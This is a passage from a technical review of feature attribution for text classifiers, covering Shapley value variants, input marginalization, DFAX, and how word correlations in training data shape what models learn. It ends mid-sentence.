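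The scores agree on "performances" because both methods subtract outputs that differ only in how that word is treated. Leave-one-out compares two versions of the same review. Each step of the Shapley calculation compares two averages in which the other missing words come from the same distribution. If the word never affects the output, all these differences are zero.

### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement *Dummy*, and Janzing and colleagues call it "Sensitivity". A feature is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have, and the axiom requires its score to be zero. For a text classifier, this means that a word the model does not rely on must get a score of zero.

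The argument for the axiom is that an explanation should describe only what the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness rule that forbids a model to use a feature. The developers comply, but an auditor's explanation method gives the feature a large score, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the developers broke the rule. A model that ignores the word "performances" could fail an audit for the same reason.

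Methods called Shapley values don't necessarily satisfy this requirement. Shapley's original theorem has a Dummy condition too, but it applies to the function v, which depends on how one fills in the missing words. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, and the model used only three. Shapley values that compared each patient with a fixed reference gave the other seven measurements zero, but a version that filled in missing measurements to fit the known ones didn't give all seven zero.

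Janzing and colleagues also compared interventional values with values that depend on context, using simulated data and motion readings from smartphones. They took α(x − average) as the correct score, where α is the feature's weight in a linear model, and the interventional values came closer to it. This proves little for features the model uses, because the formula they chose is also the definition of the interventional value for a linear model. The result means more for features with a weight of zero, because nearly everyone who wants to describe the model itself would accept zero as the right score.

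Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, agree that interventional methods give a score of zero to a dummy, a feature that never changes the output. They object that these methods run the model on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, answers that this is a practical difficulty caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and that it can often be reduced. The objection doesn't affect dummies, since their score is zero even when the model is run on nonsense inputs. It does matter for a word that changes the output only in sentences nobody would write. Such a word counts as used under the strict definition, and interventional methods may give it a nonzero score.

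### When either of two words is enough

The Dummy axiom requires an unused word to get a score of zero, but a word with a score of zero may still be one the model uses. Suppose again that a model outputs 0.9 if a review contains "great" or "superb", and that it outputs 0.1 otherwise. In a review with both words, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero because removing either one leaves the output at 0.9, even though the output would fall to 0.1 if both were removed.

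*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this problem with a small network whose output stops rising once either of two inputs is on. When both are on, turning off just one doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero, so gradient methods miss both inputs too. The problem is probably common in text, because reviewers who like a film tend to praise it more than once.

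One reply is to test more reviews, since a review with only one of the two words can show whether the model relies on that word. But this doesn't explain how the model classified the original review, and it fails if the two words always occur together.

Another reply is to remove words in groups. Deleting "great" and "superb" together lowers the output by 0.8. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest group of words whose removal changes the predicted label, which in this example has to include both. A search for the smallest group to keep would find only one of them, since either is enough for the predicted label. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested explanation methods on images with two patches that each sufficed for the output. Extremal Perturbation, a method that looks for a small region to keep, tended to credit only one patch. Most other methods credited both, but sometimes for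 a bad reason. One of them also credited a patch that had no effect on the output.

Averaging over subsets also solves the problem, because it gives both words credit. If the reference is a review with neither word, adding either word first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the full increase of 0.8.

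The drawback is the amount of computation. The hotel reviews that Li and colleagues used averaged about 120 words. For a review of that length, leave-one-out takes 121 runs of the model. Testing every pair of words takes another 7,140 runs, and testing every subset would take 2^120, or about 10^36. Computing interventional Shapley values would take even more, because each subset requires several fill-ins.

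In practice, researchers use approximations. Li and colleagues trained a second network to choose which words to remove, and rewarded it for changing the label with few deletions. With one of their two classifiers, this network sometimes removed passages about aspects of the hotel that the classifier was not rating. They took this as a weakness of the classifier, but the search did not try every group of words, so it may have missed a smaller group that would also change the label. SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values, tests a random sample of subsets. DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input and needs only one backward pass. When either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, DeepLIFT can credit both. But when the output is the smaller of two inputs, the simpler version of DeepLIFT gives all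 the credit to the smaller input, although both matter.

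## The view that explanations should keep to the distribution the model has learned

Some researchers consider a classifier's outputs for out-of-distribution inputs, such as "The were excellent", almost worthless as evidence. An explanation based on these outputs may describe an accident of training rather than how the classifier handles real reviews.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) accept that explaining a model usually requires running it on altered inputs. They object to using inputs far from the training data, because models with the same training data and similar test accuracy give different outputs on them. They compare this to asking an unschooled five-year-old about algebraic topology, where the child may answer but the answer won't help.

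Ungrammatical sentences can also distort an explanation systematically. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical sentiment classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and turns the output negative, so almost every word seems essential. Deleting words from a negative review leaves the output negative, so no word seems to matter. Instead of deleting "masterpiece", Harbecke and Alt would replace it with a word that fits the sentence, such as "classic" or "failure".

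How much this argument matters depends on what the explanation is for. Freiesleben and König concede that unnatural inputs reveal more about a model and can help with debugging and robustness checks. People who try to evade a toxicity filter will send it misspelled and broken sentences, so its developers need to know how it handles them. Someone who wants to know why the filter blocked an ordinary comment has less use for that information.

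### What "the distribution the model has learned" can mean

A distribution over texts gives every possible text a probability. The phrase can refer to the distribution behind the training data. In the invented corpus, 40% of reviews contain both "great" and "performances", and 10% contain "great" without "performances". Counting can estimate these probabilities for two words, but not for whole texts, because almost every long review is unique.

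"The distribution the model has learned" can also mean a language model's estimate of which texts are likely. BERT, for example, can use the surrounding words to estimate how probable each word is at a given position. These probabilities form the *conditional distribution*, whereas the *marginal distribution* is how often each word occurs overall. But the language model is separate from the classifier and may have learned mostly from books and encyclopedia articles.

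Finally, the phrase can refer to the inputs that training has prepared the classifier to handle. These may include unnatural text, for example if developers trained it on sentences with blanks. One of Harbecke and Alt's classifiers learned to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones like "many evidence was provided". Ungrammatical sentences are normal inputs for this classifier, but a language model that fills gaps with fitting words tends not to produce them.

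An ordinary classifier learns p(label | text), the probability of each label given the text, but not a distribution over texts. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such classifiers *discriminative*. The invented model would be the same if "great" appeared in 90% of reviews, or if "performances" never appeared alongside it. A method that depends on how common these words are must get that information from another source.

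*Generative* classifiers do learn a distribution over texts and labels: p(text, label), the probability that a text and a label occur together. They choose the label that makes this probability highest. The simplest example is naive Bayes, which assumes that words occur independently among texts with the same label. From the invented corpus it would learn that "great" appears in 90% of positive reviews and "performances" in 74%. Its estimate of the share of positive reviews containing both would therefore be 0.9 × 0.74 = 67%, although the true share is 72%. So even a generative classifier's learned distribution can differ from the training data.

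The independence assumption also affects which words naive Bayes uses. A version that accounts for both present and absent words would output 0.76 for a review with only "great" and 0.96 for one with both "great" and "performances". It therefore relies on "performances", although the positive share is 90% in both cases. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) note in *Same Text, Different Prediction* that generative classifiers are not inherently immune to learning shortcuts.

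Classifiers built on BERT are usually discriminative, even though BERT starts out as a language model. Developers add a layer that outputs label probabilities and then train the network on labeled texts. The resulting classifier may keep some information about which words go together, but it doesn't output a probability for the text.

### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replace a word with each of its plausible alternatives and average the classifier's outputs. A classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with probability 0.979, but with probability 0.890 when they replaced the second comma with the padding token, a filler that evens out the lengths of texts. This drop makes the comma seem to contribute to the positive rating. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual input, because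 neural networks tend to give lower probabilities to inputs unlike their training data.

Input marginalization uses BERT to estimate which tokens could stand in the comma's place. "A" has a likelihood of 0.009 there and leaves the output at 0.977. "Not" lowers the output to 0.457, but its likelihood is only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. The average is

p(y | x without i) = Σ p(y | x with w at position i) × p(w | x without i),

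where y is the label, x is the text and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The classifier supplies the first factor and BERT supplies the second. BERT processes a sentence with a blank in it, which is what it learned to do in training, while the classifier receives only complete sentences.

The score compares this average with the original output on a scale of log-odds:

a_i = log2 odds(y | x) − log2 odds(y | x without i), with odds = p / (1 − p).

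A score of 1 means that the odds of the label are twice as high with the original word as with the average replacement. For the padding token, the odds fall from 0.979/0.021 = 46.6 to 0.890/0.110 = 8.1, which gives the comma a score of 2.5. For input marginalization, suppose that the remaining likelihood of 0.989 belongs to tokens that leave the output at 0.979, such as the comma itself. The average is then

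0.989 × 0.979 + 0.009 × 0.977 + 0.002 × 0.457 ≈ 0.978,

and the comma's score is about 0.07. The original word is always one of the candidates, so a word that its context makes almost certain gets a score near zero, whether or not the classifier uses it.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and running the classifier on every token at each position would be slow. Kim and colleagues therefore drop candidates with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less and divide the sum by the total likelihood of those that remain. This left an average of 791 candidates per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A cut-off of 0.001 left 33 candidates and still gave a correlation of 0.9928. Keeping the 100 most likely candidates at every position gave a lower correlation, 0.9823, because some positions have many plausible words and others have few. Even with 791 candidates, a sentence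 of 20 tokens takes about 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

The method can also replace two words together, which would help when either "great" or "superb" is enough for a positive output. BERT first estimates how likely each replacement for one word is with both positions blank. It then fills in a replacement for that word and estimates how likely each replacement for the other word is. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 791 candidates at each position make more than 600,000 pairs.

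The choice of language model can change the scores substantially. In Kim and colleagues' examples, "film" scored 0.256 and "movie" 0.631 with standard BERT. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. The classifier had not changed, so part of each score reflected the language model. Kim and colleagues thought the new scores more reasonable because neither word should matter much to a review's sentiment. They were judging what is plausible, though, and the classifier might in fact use both words.

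Harbecke and Alt proposed nearly the same method in the same year but used the plain difference in probability. They applied it to a classifier that correctly rated "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and drew 100 replacements for "forced" from BERT. With "cold", the classifier rated the text negative with full confidence, but with "warm" or "beautiful" it rated the text positive with almost full confidence. Their method therefore gave "forced" a high score, while the method of deleting the word did not. Replacing a word also adds a new one, so part of the score comes from the praise in words like "warm".

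Harbecke and Alt's scores from replacing words had a correlation with scores from deleting them of 0.60 for natural language inference, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether sentences are acceptable. The choice between deleting and replacing words therefore affects the scores, but low correlations don't show which scores are more faithful. Harbecke and Alt also admit that a language model can produce sentences that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

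### Conditional Shapley values

The interventional Shapley value fills in missing words regardless of the known ones. The *conditional* Shapley value averages only over texts that share the known words:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here X is a random text, f(X) is the classifier's output and x_S stands for the known words. For an invented review with both "great" and "performances", the values are:

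| Words known | Reviews in the average | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | all 1,000 | 0.5 |
| "great" | the 500 with "great" | 0.9 |
| "performances" | the 500 with "performances" | 0.74 |
| both | the 400 with both | 0.9 |

The interventional calculation gave 0.5 for "performances" alone. The conditional value is higher, at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because 80% of reviews with "performances" also contain "great". Averaging over the two orders in which the words can be added gives "great" a score of (0.4 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.28 and "performances" a score of (0.24 + 0) / 2 = 0.12, although the model ignores "performances". Sarpong and Commey point out that conditional and interventional values agree only when the features are independent.

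Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that v(S) should be the best estimate of the output for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is best in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared error. They regard the version that ignores context as a shortcut for calculating this average, and argue that the shortcut can be very inaccurate when features are correlated.

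To measure the error, they simulated ten correlated features. The standard shortcut missed the true conditional values by 1.182 on average, while the best of their own methods missed them by 0.199. The experiment shows that one can estimate conditional values much more accurately than the shortcut does. But the experiment used conditional values as the correct answers, so it can't show that they are a better explanation than interventional ones.

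The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, then combined related features into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their method and lowered it most under the shortcut.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a broader case for conditional values. Like Kumar and colleagues, they object to running a model on features combined from different examples, a problem they call "garbage-in-garbage-out". Rozenfeld, who prefers interventional values, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license, which is an impossible input of this kind.

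Frye and colleagues tested interventional and conditional explanations on 10,000 simulated data points with 20 features each. For 99% of the points, all 20 features lay near 0 or all lay near 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features lay near the opposite value from the rest. A detector identified every outlier correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as right if it gave those five features the highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional calculation mixed points near 0 with points near 1, which created new outliers. However, the standard for a right explanation came from how the researchers generated the data, not from a separate check of which features the detector used.

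Conditional values depend only on what a model does with realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same explanation, even if one uses a feature that the other ignores. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its conditional value was similar to that of the original network.

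In this report's terms, the new network had largely stopped relying on the entry for sex, presumably because other entries carried much the same information. The zero is correct for that entry, but an auditor would be wrong to infer from it that the network now treated men and women differently than before, because its decisions had hardly changed.

Conditional values are also closely related to the word counts in the training data. If a classifier's outputs match the true probabilities, v(S) is the probability of the label given the known features. The value of 0.74 for "performances" is the share of positive reviews among those that contain the word. Frye and colleagues confirmed the connection with a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated Shapley values from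 the models' accuracy. These Shapley values matched the conditional values of the original model. Retraining measures how useful a feature is for predicting the label, so the match suggests that conditional values do too.

Conditional values are hard to calculate for real texts because hardly any two long reviews share the same 50 words, so there are too few matching reviews to average over. Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model that fills in the missing features or a second network that predicts the classifier's output from incomplete inputs. On images of handwritten digits, the squared error was 0.0257 with the generative model and 0.0121 with the second network, compared with 0.0448 when features were filled in regardless of context. The second network also needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier, but a new one has to be trained for each classifier.

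Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, think that the right version depends on who wants the explanation. Suppose a court's program predicts reoffending from past convictions alone, and past convictions are correlated with race. A convict who asks whether the program uses race should get an explanation that gives race a score of zero. Suppose instead that a hospital's program predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone, and heart rate is correlated with obesity. A patient may want to see obesity credited, since losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk. But losing weight would do this only if obesity affects heart rate, and Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that conditional values reflect only the correlation.

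They therefore split each conditional value into two parts. The direct part is the effect of setting a feature while the unknown features keep their previous distribution. The rest comes from the information the feature gives about the unknown ones. For "performances" in the invented review, the direct part is 0, and the entire score of 0.12 comes from the information the word gives about "great". The score of 0.28 for "great" is entirely direct.

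### DFAX

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and rule out artificial inputs. They define feature attribution as scoring how much each feature's value influenced a prediction, using a data set from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. A score is valid only if that distribution supports it, and the explanation must come from the unmodified data set. These requirements exclude LIME and the usual ways of calculating Shapley values. Read literally, they also exclude input marginalization, since even a plausible replacement creates a sentence that is not in the data.

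Li and Ting acknowledge that the excluded methods have a different aim, to understand a model's behavior on all possible inputs, but they believe this has few practical uses. Their definition of a valid attribution includes that judgment, so it can't be used as an independent argument against those methods.

Their own method, DFAX, starts by running the classifier once on every example in the data set. It then sorts the examples into those with the same predicted class as the input and those with any other prediction. The score of feature s in input x is

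I(x, s) = p_s(x | same predicted class) − p_s(x | other predicted classes),

where p_s is the density of examples around x's value for that feature. A high score means that the value is common among examples with the same prediction and rare among the others. For numerical features, DFAX estimates the density by adding up a contribution from every example, which is larger the closer the example's value is to x's.

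For a word that is either present or absent, the density is the share of texts that contain it. The invented model predicts "positive" for the 500 reviews with "great" and "negative" for the other 500. "Great" therefore gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1, and "performances", which the model ignores, gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. DFAX counts words much as an auditor of the training data would, but it uses the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. Li and Ting note that DFAX can also use the true labels, in which case the scores describe the data without reference to any classifier.

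After the first run, DFAX needs no further access to the classifier. This makes it fast, and also useful when the classifier takes a lot of computation to run or its owner restricts access. In a comparison on three data sets, DFAX was the fastest method on each, often by orders of magnitude.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten data sets, including images, medical records and film reviews, and explained 100 predictions from each. For the *deletion score*, they replaced features with random numbers, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the probability of the predicted class as they did so. The score is the average of these probabilities, so a low score means the probability fell quickly. For the *insertion score*, they put the features back in the same order, and a high score is better. The table gives the results for two versions of DFAX with different density estimates, the five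 methods they compared it with, and a random ranking.

| Method | Deletion, average of ten data sets | Insertion, average of ten data sets | Deletion, film reviews | Insertion, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX (Gaussian) | 0.324 | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.991 |
| DFAX (SiNNE) | 0.334 | 0.747 | 0.068 | 0.990 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.314 | 0.955 |
| LINEX | 0.529 | 0.633 | 0.612 | 0.871 |
| SLISE | 0.546 | 0.607 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
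| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.624 |
| MAPLE | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.748 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.703 | 0.767 |

The two versions of DFAX ranked first and second on nine of the ten data sets. The exception was a diabetes data set, where DLIME, a variant of LIME that uses only real examples, did about as well. SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking.

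In another test, Li and Ting used 527 cells from breast tumors, each described by the activity of 314 genes. For each cell, they kept the values of the 157 genes that a method scored highest and replaced the rest with random values. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 95.64% of cells when DFAX scored the genes and for 79.51% when DLIME did.

Both tests run the classifier on inputs that are partly random noise, which Li and Ting's definition forbids. Li and Ting reply that the definition applies only to how a method builds its explanations, not to how researchers evaluate them. That makes the tests consistent with the definition, but it doesn't answer the original concern. If a classifier's outputs for unnatural inputs are a poor guide to how it handles real ones, then high scores in these tests are weak evidence that DFAX explains the classifier's behavior on real inputs. Someone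 who accepts the tests as good evidence has less reason to reject explanations based on altered inputs.

The film reviews, the only text data set, were also a favorable case for DFAX. The classifier was naive Bayes, which compares how likely each feature's value is under each label. DFAX compares nearly the same quantities, one feature at a time, so it probably fits this classifier better than it would fit a neural network in which a word's effect depends on its context. Li and Ting show that DFAX picked out "bad" in a review that mentioned "the humor, characterization, poignancy, and intelligence of a bad sitcom", while DLIME picked "humor". "Bad" is the more plausible choice, but the example includes no test of how changing either word affects the output.

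## Do word correlations in the training data pass into the model?

If two words always occur together, the training data cannot settle which of them a model uses. Suppose that in the invented corpus every review with "great" also contained "performances", and the other way round. Then 500 reviews would contain both words, and 90% of those would be positive. The other 500 would contain neither, and 10% of those would be positive. At least five different models fit these reviews equally well:

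| Model | Both words | Neither word | Only "great" | Only "performances" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only "great" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| uses only "performances" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| adds 0.4 for each word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| needs both words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| needs either word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All five models give the same output for every training review, so they make the same errors. Minimizing errors therefore doesn't favor any of them, and counting words in the data can't show which one training produced. The models differ only on reviews that contain one word without the other, so someone has to run the trained model on such a review to find out which one it is.

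The original invented corpus contains 200 reviews with only one of the two words, "great" or "performances". A model that uses "great" classifies 180 of them correctly, while a model that uses "performances" gets only 20 right, so training strongly favors "great". The other 800 reviews don't favor either word, because both models classify them identically.

Real words occur apart more often than this, but real models can also learn far more rules. If a model has one weight for each of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI and is trained on 1,000 texts, its weights can change in at least 27,000 independent ways without changing its output for any of those texts. Neural networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The rule a network learns therefore depends partly on its starting point and on how developers train it, and only experiments can show how often an association in the data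 passes into the model.

### Accuracy on usual and unusual labels

Serrano and colleagues checked whether models' mistakes reflect these associations. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores in the training data, leaving out very common words such as "the". A test example belongs to the *usual-label* set if it contains one of these words and has the word's usual label, such as "contradiction" for "nobody". It belongs to the *unusual-label* set if it contains one of the words but has a different label. An example with several of the words can belong to both sets. A model that has learned the associations should do better on the usual-label set.

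To check whether a difference could be luck, they used a *permutation test*, which keeps the number of correct answers fixed and spreads them over the examples at random. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the usual-label set gets at least as many correct answers as it actually got. Suppose a model gets all six usual-label examples right and one of four unusual-label examples. There are 120 ways to place seven correct answers among ten examples, and four of them make all six usual-label answers correct, so the p-value is 4/120, or about 0.033.

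The researchers took RoBERTa-large, a network already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on labeled examples from three data sets. They did this three times per data set, with different random starting conditions. On SNLI and on QQP, a set of question pairs that may or may not be duplicates, every p-value was at most 2.3 × 10^-17. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the p-values were 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, which is weak evidence at best.

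They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, without first training it on other text. On QNLI its p-value was 3.1 × 10^-61. So the same labeled data left a clear trace in one network and hardly any in another. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because a less accurate model makes more mistakes, which give the test more to detect. But the result fits the earlier finding by Ravuru and Srivastava that BERT and RoBERTa relied on different patterns after training on the same data.

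### What a gap in accuracy leaves open

A tiny p-value does not mean a large effect. In the example with ten texts, the model was right on 100% of the usual-label examples and 25% of the others. With ten times as many texts and the same two percentages, the model is no more biased, but the p-value falls from 0.033 to about 3 × 10^-17.

The test can also flag a word that the model ignores. In the original invented corpus, 370 reviews with "performances" are positive and 130 are negative, if the labels fall exactly at their expected shares. The model that uses only "great" is right on 360 of the 370 positive reviews (97%) but only 90 of the 130 negative ones (69%). The p-value for this gap is again about 3 × 10^-17, although adding or deleting "performances" never changes the model's output. Both words appear mostly in positive reviews, so errors caused by "great" produce a gap for both.

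A model can also rely on a word without having a gap in accuracy for it. For example, a model that classifies "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly relies on "good", "bad" and "not", but it makes no errors and so has no gap for any of them. The permutation test is therefore good evidence that, overall, a model's errors lean in the same direction as the associations, but it can't establish that the model relies on "nobody" or any other particular word.

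Some examples are also harder than others. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of both question-answering models and human annotators across two groups of questions that differed in one suspect feature. When the questions were split by answer length, BERT did 12.5 percentage points worse on one group, but the humans' gap was 13.6 points, so BERT's gap is no evidence of a shortcut. When they were split by how close the answer was to words from the question, BERT's gap was 8.6 points and the humans' was 0.3, so natural difficulty can't explain BERT's gap. Serrano and colleagues' test has no such human comparison.

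Changing the word itself gives more direct evidence. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but ends by saying that this film didn't work. A classifier rated it positive. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott" changed the rating to negative, although the review's opinion was the same. This shows that the classifier used the name, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

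### Removing the associations from the data

Another way to find out whether associations pass into a model is to weaken them and train again. Serrano and colleagues did this by giving some training examples more weight than others. They searched for weights q that satisfy, for every word w and every label y,

(total q of examples with w and label y) / (total q of examples with w) = 1 / (number of labels).

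With two labels, each word would then appear with each label half of the time. No set of weights achieved this exactly for the thousands of words that occurred at least 100 times. The average deviation still fell from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI, from 0.042 to 0.012 on QNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 on QQP. On MultiNLI, which had little imbalance before weighting, it rose from 0.022 to 0.084, and the researchers did not train models on that version.

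The table gives the p-values for models trained on the original and the reweighted data.

| Data set and model | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 1.9 × 10^-35, 1.1 × 10^-23, 2.2 × 10^-23 | 1.2 × 10^-14, 1.7 × 10^-14, 3.2 × 10^-14 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 2.4 × 10^-26, 2.6 × 10^-20, 2.3 × 10^-17 | 7.6 × 10^-20, 5.9 × 10^-7, 1.2 × 10^-5 |
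| SNLI, LSTM | 5.9 × 10^-83 | 2.0 × 10^-75 |
| QNLI, LSTM | 3.1 × 10^-61 | 1.6 × 10^-10 |
| QQP, LSTM | about 10^-638 | about 10^-762 |

Most p-values rose, which suggests that the associations had contributed to the gap. But strong evidence of bias remained in every case except RoBERTa on QNLI. The paper describes a rise for the LSTMs in general, though their p-value fell on QQP. The LSTMs were trained on no other text, so their remaining bias can't have come from earlier training.

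One explanation is that a label can depend on a pair of words. In the second invented corpus, "good" and "bad" each appear in 400 reviews without "not" and in 100 with it. If each of the 200 reviews with "not" is given four times the weight, "good" goes with positive and negative labels equally often, and so do "bad" and "not". But reviews with "good" are still always positive without "not" and negative with it. A model trained on the weighted reviews can therefore predict labels better by using all three words, although none of them is associated with a label on its own.

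Something similar may have happened in the real data. Serrano and colleagues drew 200 two-word sequences at random from each data set and found that their labels became more lopsided after the reweighting. The average deviation from the overall label shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 on QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 on QQP. They suggest that models learned the old single-word biases through such sequences, but they did not test whether the models used the sequences.

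They also suspect that the unusual examples are a poor basis for learning. "Favorite" is strongly associated with "neutral" in SNLI because the sentences describe photographs, and a photograph rarely shows what someone's favorite thing is. The few "favorite" pairs with another label may be odd or badly written. Giving these pairs extra weight makes them count for more in training but doesn't add variety.

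Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, instead removed the unusual examples. They grouped similar question pairs from QQP and removed those whose label differed from the most common one in their group, about 18% of the training data. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on similarly unusual test pairs fell from 73.5% to 31.3%, whereas removing the same number of pairs at random lowered it only to 71.8%. Putting a few unusual pairs back raised accuracy a great deal, but further gains took many more. Because they grouped the pairs by a network's internal representations rather than by particular words, the experiment shows that regularities in the data shape what a model learns, but not which words are involved.

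### How easily a model can detect a feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that when two features both predict the label, which one the model uses depends on how many training examples separate the two and how easily the network can detect each one. They call ease of detection *extractability*.

They measured it with a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). A model learns to detect a feature from a growing set of examples. Before it sees the answers for each new block of examples, it has to assign them probabilities, and it pays −log2(p) bits for an answer to which it gave probability p:

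description length = −Σ log2 p(answer | example, all earlier blocks).

Encoding an answer takes 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. Two features may both reach 99% accuracy, but the one the model learns from fewer examples has the shorter description length and is more extractable.

In their simplest experiment, a small LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers. The label always followed a target rule, and in most of the training data the number 2 appeared exactly when the rule held. The researchers replaced some of the 200,000 training sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but broke the rule. Detecting the 2 took about 400 bits. One rule, that the sequence contains a 1, took 290 bits to detect, and the model learned to follow it from only 200 counterexamples. Another rule, that the first number equals the last, took almost 400,000 bits, and the model kept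 relying on the 2 even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

They repeated this with pre-trained networks and 20 sets of English sentences generated from templates. The networks had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, because the negation applies to "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although it also contains a negation. A network trained only on grammatical sentences with a negation and ungrammatical ones without could learn the grammar or just look for "no" and "not".

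For each set, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the network performed almost perfectly. The easier the grammatical rule was to detect relative to the misleading cue, the fewer counterexamples the network needed. The correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In the sets where the rule was easier to detect than the cue, networks followed the rule even when the training data contained no counterexamples. So a model may not use a cue even if it matches the label on every training example. No one could have predicted this from counts, since the cue and the rule had exactly the same association with the label.

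Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes reliance. Showing that would require making a feature easier to detect, changing nothing else, and then fine-tuning the network. But other work has found the same relationship outside grammar. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a study in which the extractability of gender predicted gender bias in programs that classify biographies. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards instead of labeled examples. One of its cues for sentiment was the choice between "film" and "movie". This irrelevant cue was easier for GPT-2 to detect than the sentiment itself, taking 113 bits compared with 174.

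### Contests between 37 features

In 2026, researchers ran a much larger set of comparisons on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. They used 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English and computer code or prose. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on two of the four possible combinations and tested it on the other two:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
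| Spanish | training, class X | test |
| English | test | training, class Y |

In one contest, the researchers fine-tuned a model to put Spanish code in class X and English prose in class Y. A model that had learned to recognize Spanish would then put Spanish prose in class X, while one that had learned to recognize code would put it in class Y. The model classified the prose by its language. The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both directions (here, also on English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests.

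The results were regular enough to give each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, like a chess rating. The difference between two features' strengths predicts how strongly the classifier will favor one over the other. To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the result for the missing one. With fine-tuning, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favor in 92.4% of pairs.

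For *probes* the figure was 96.5%. A probe is a simple classifier that works on a network's internal activity and leaves the network itself unchanged. A short calculation explains much of its behavior. Suppose that switching from English to Spanish shifts the average activity by a vector a, and switching from prose to code shifts it by b. The two training classes then differ by a + b, and a simple probe measures how far a text lies in that direction. Spanish prose lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

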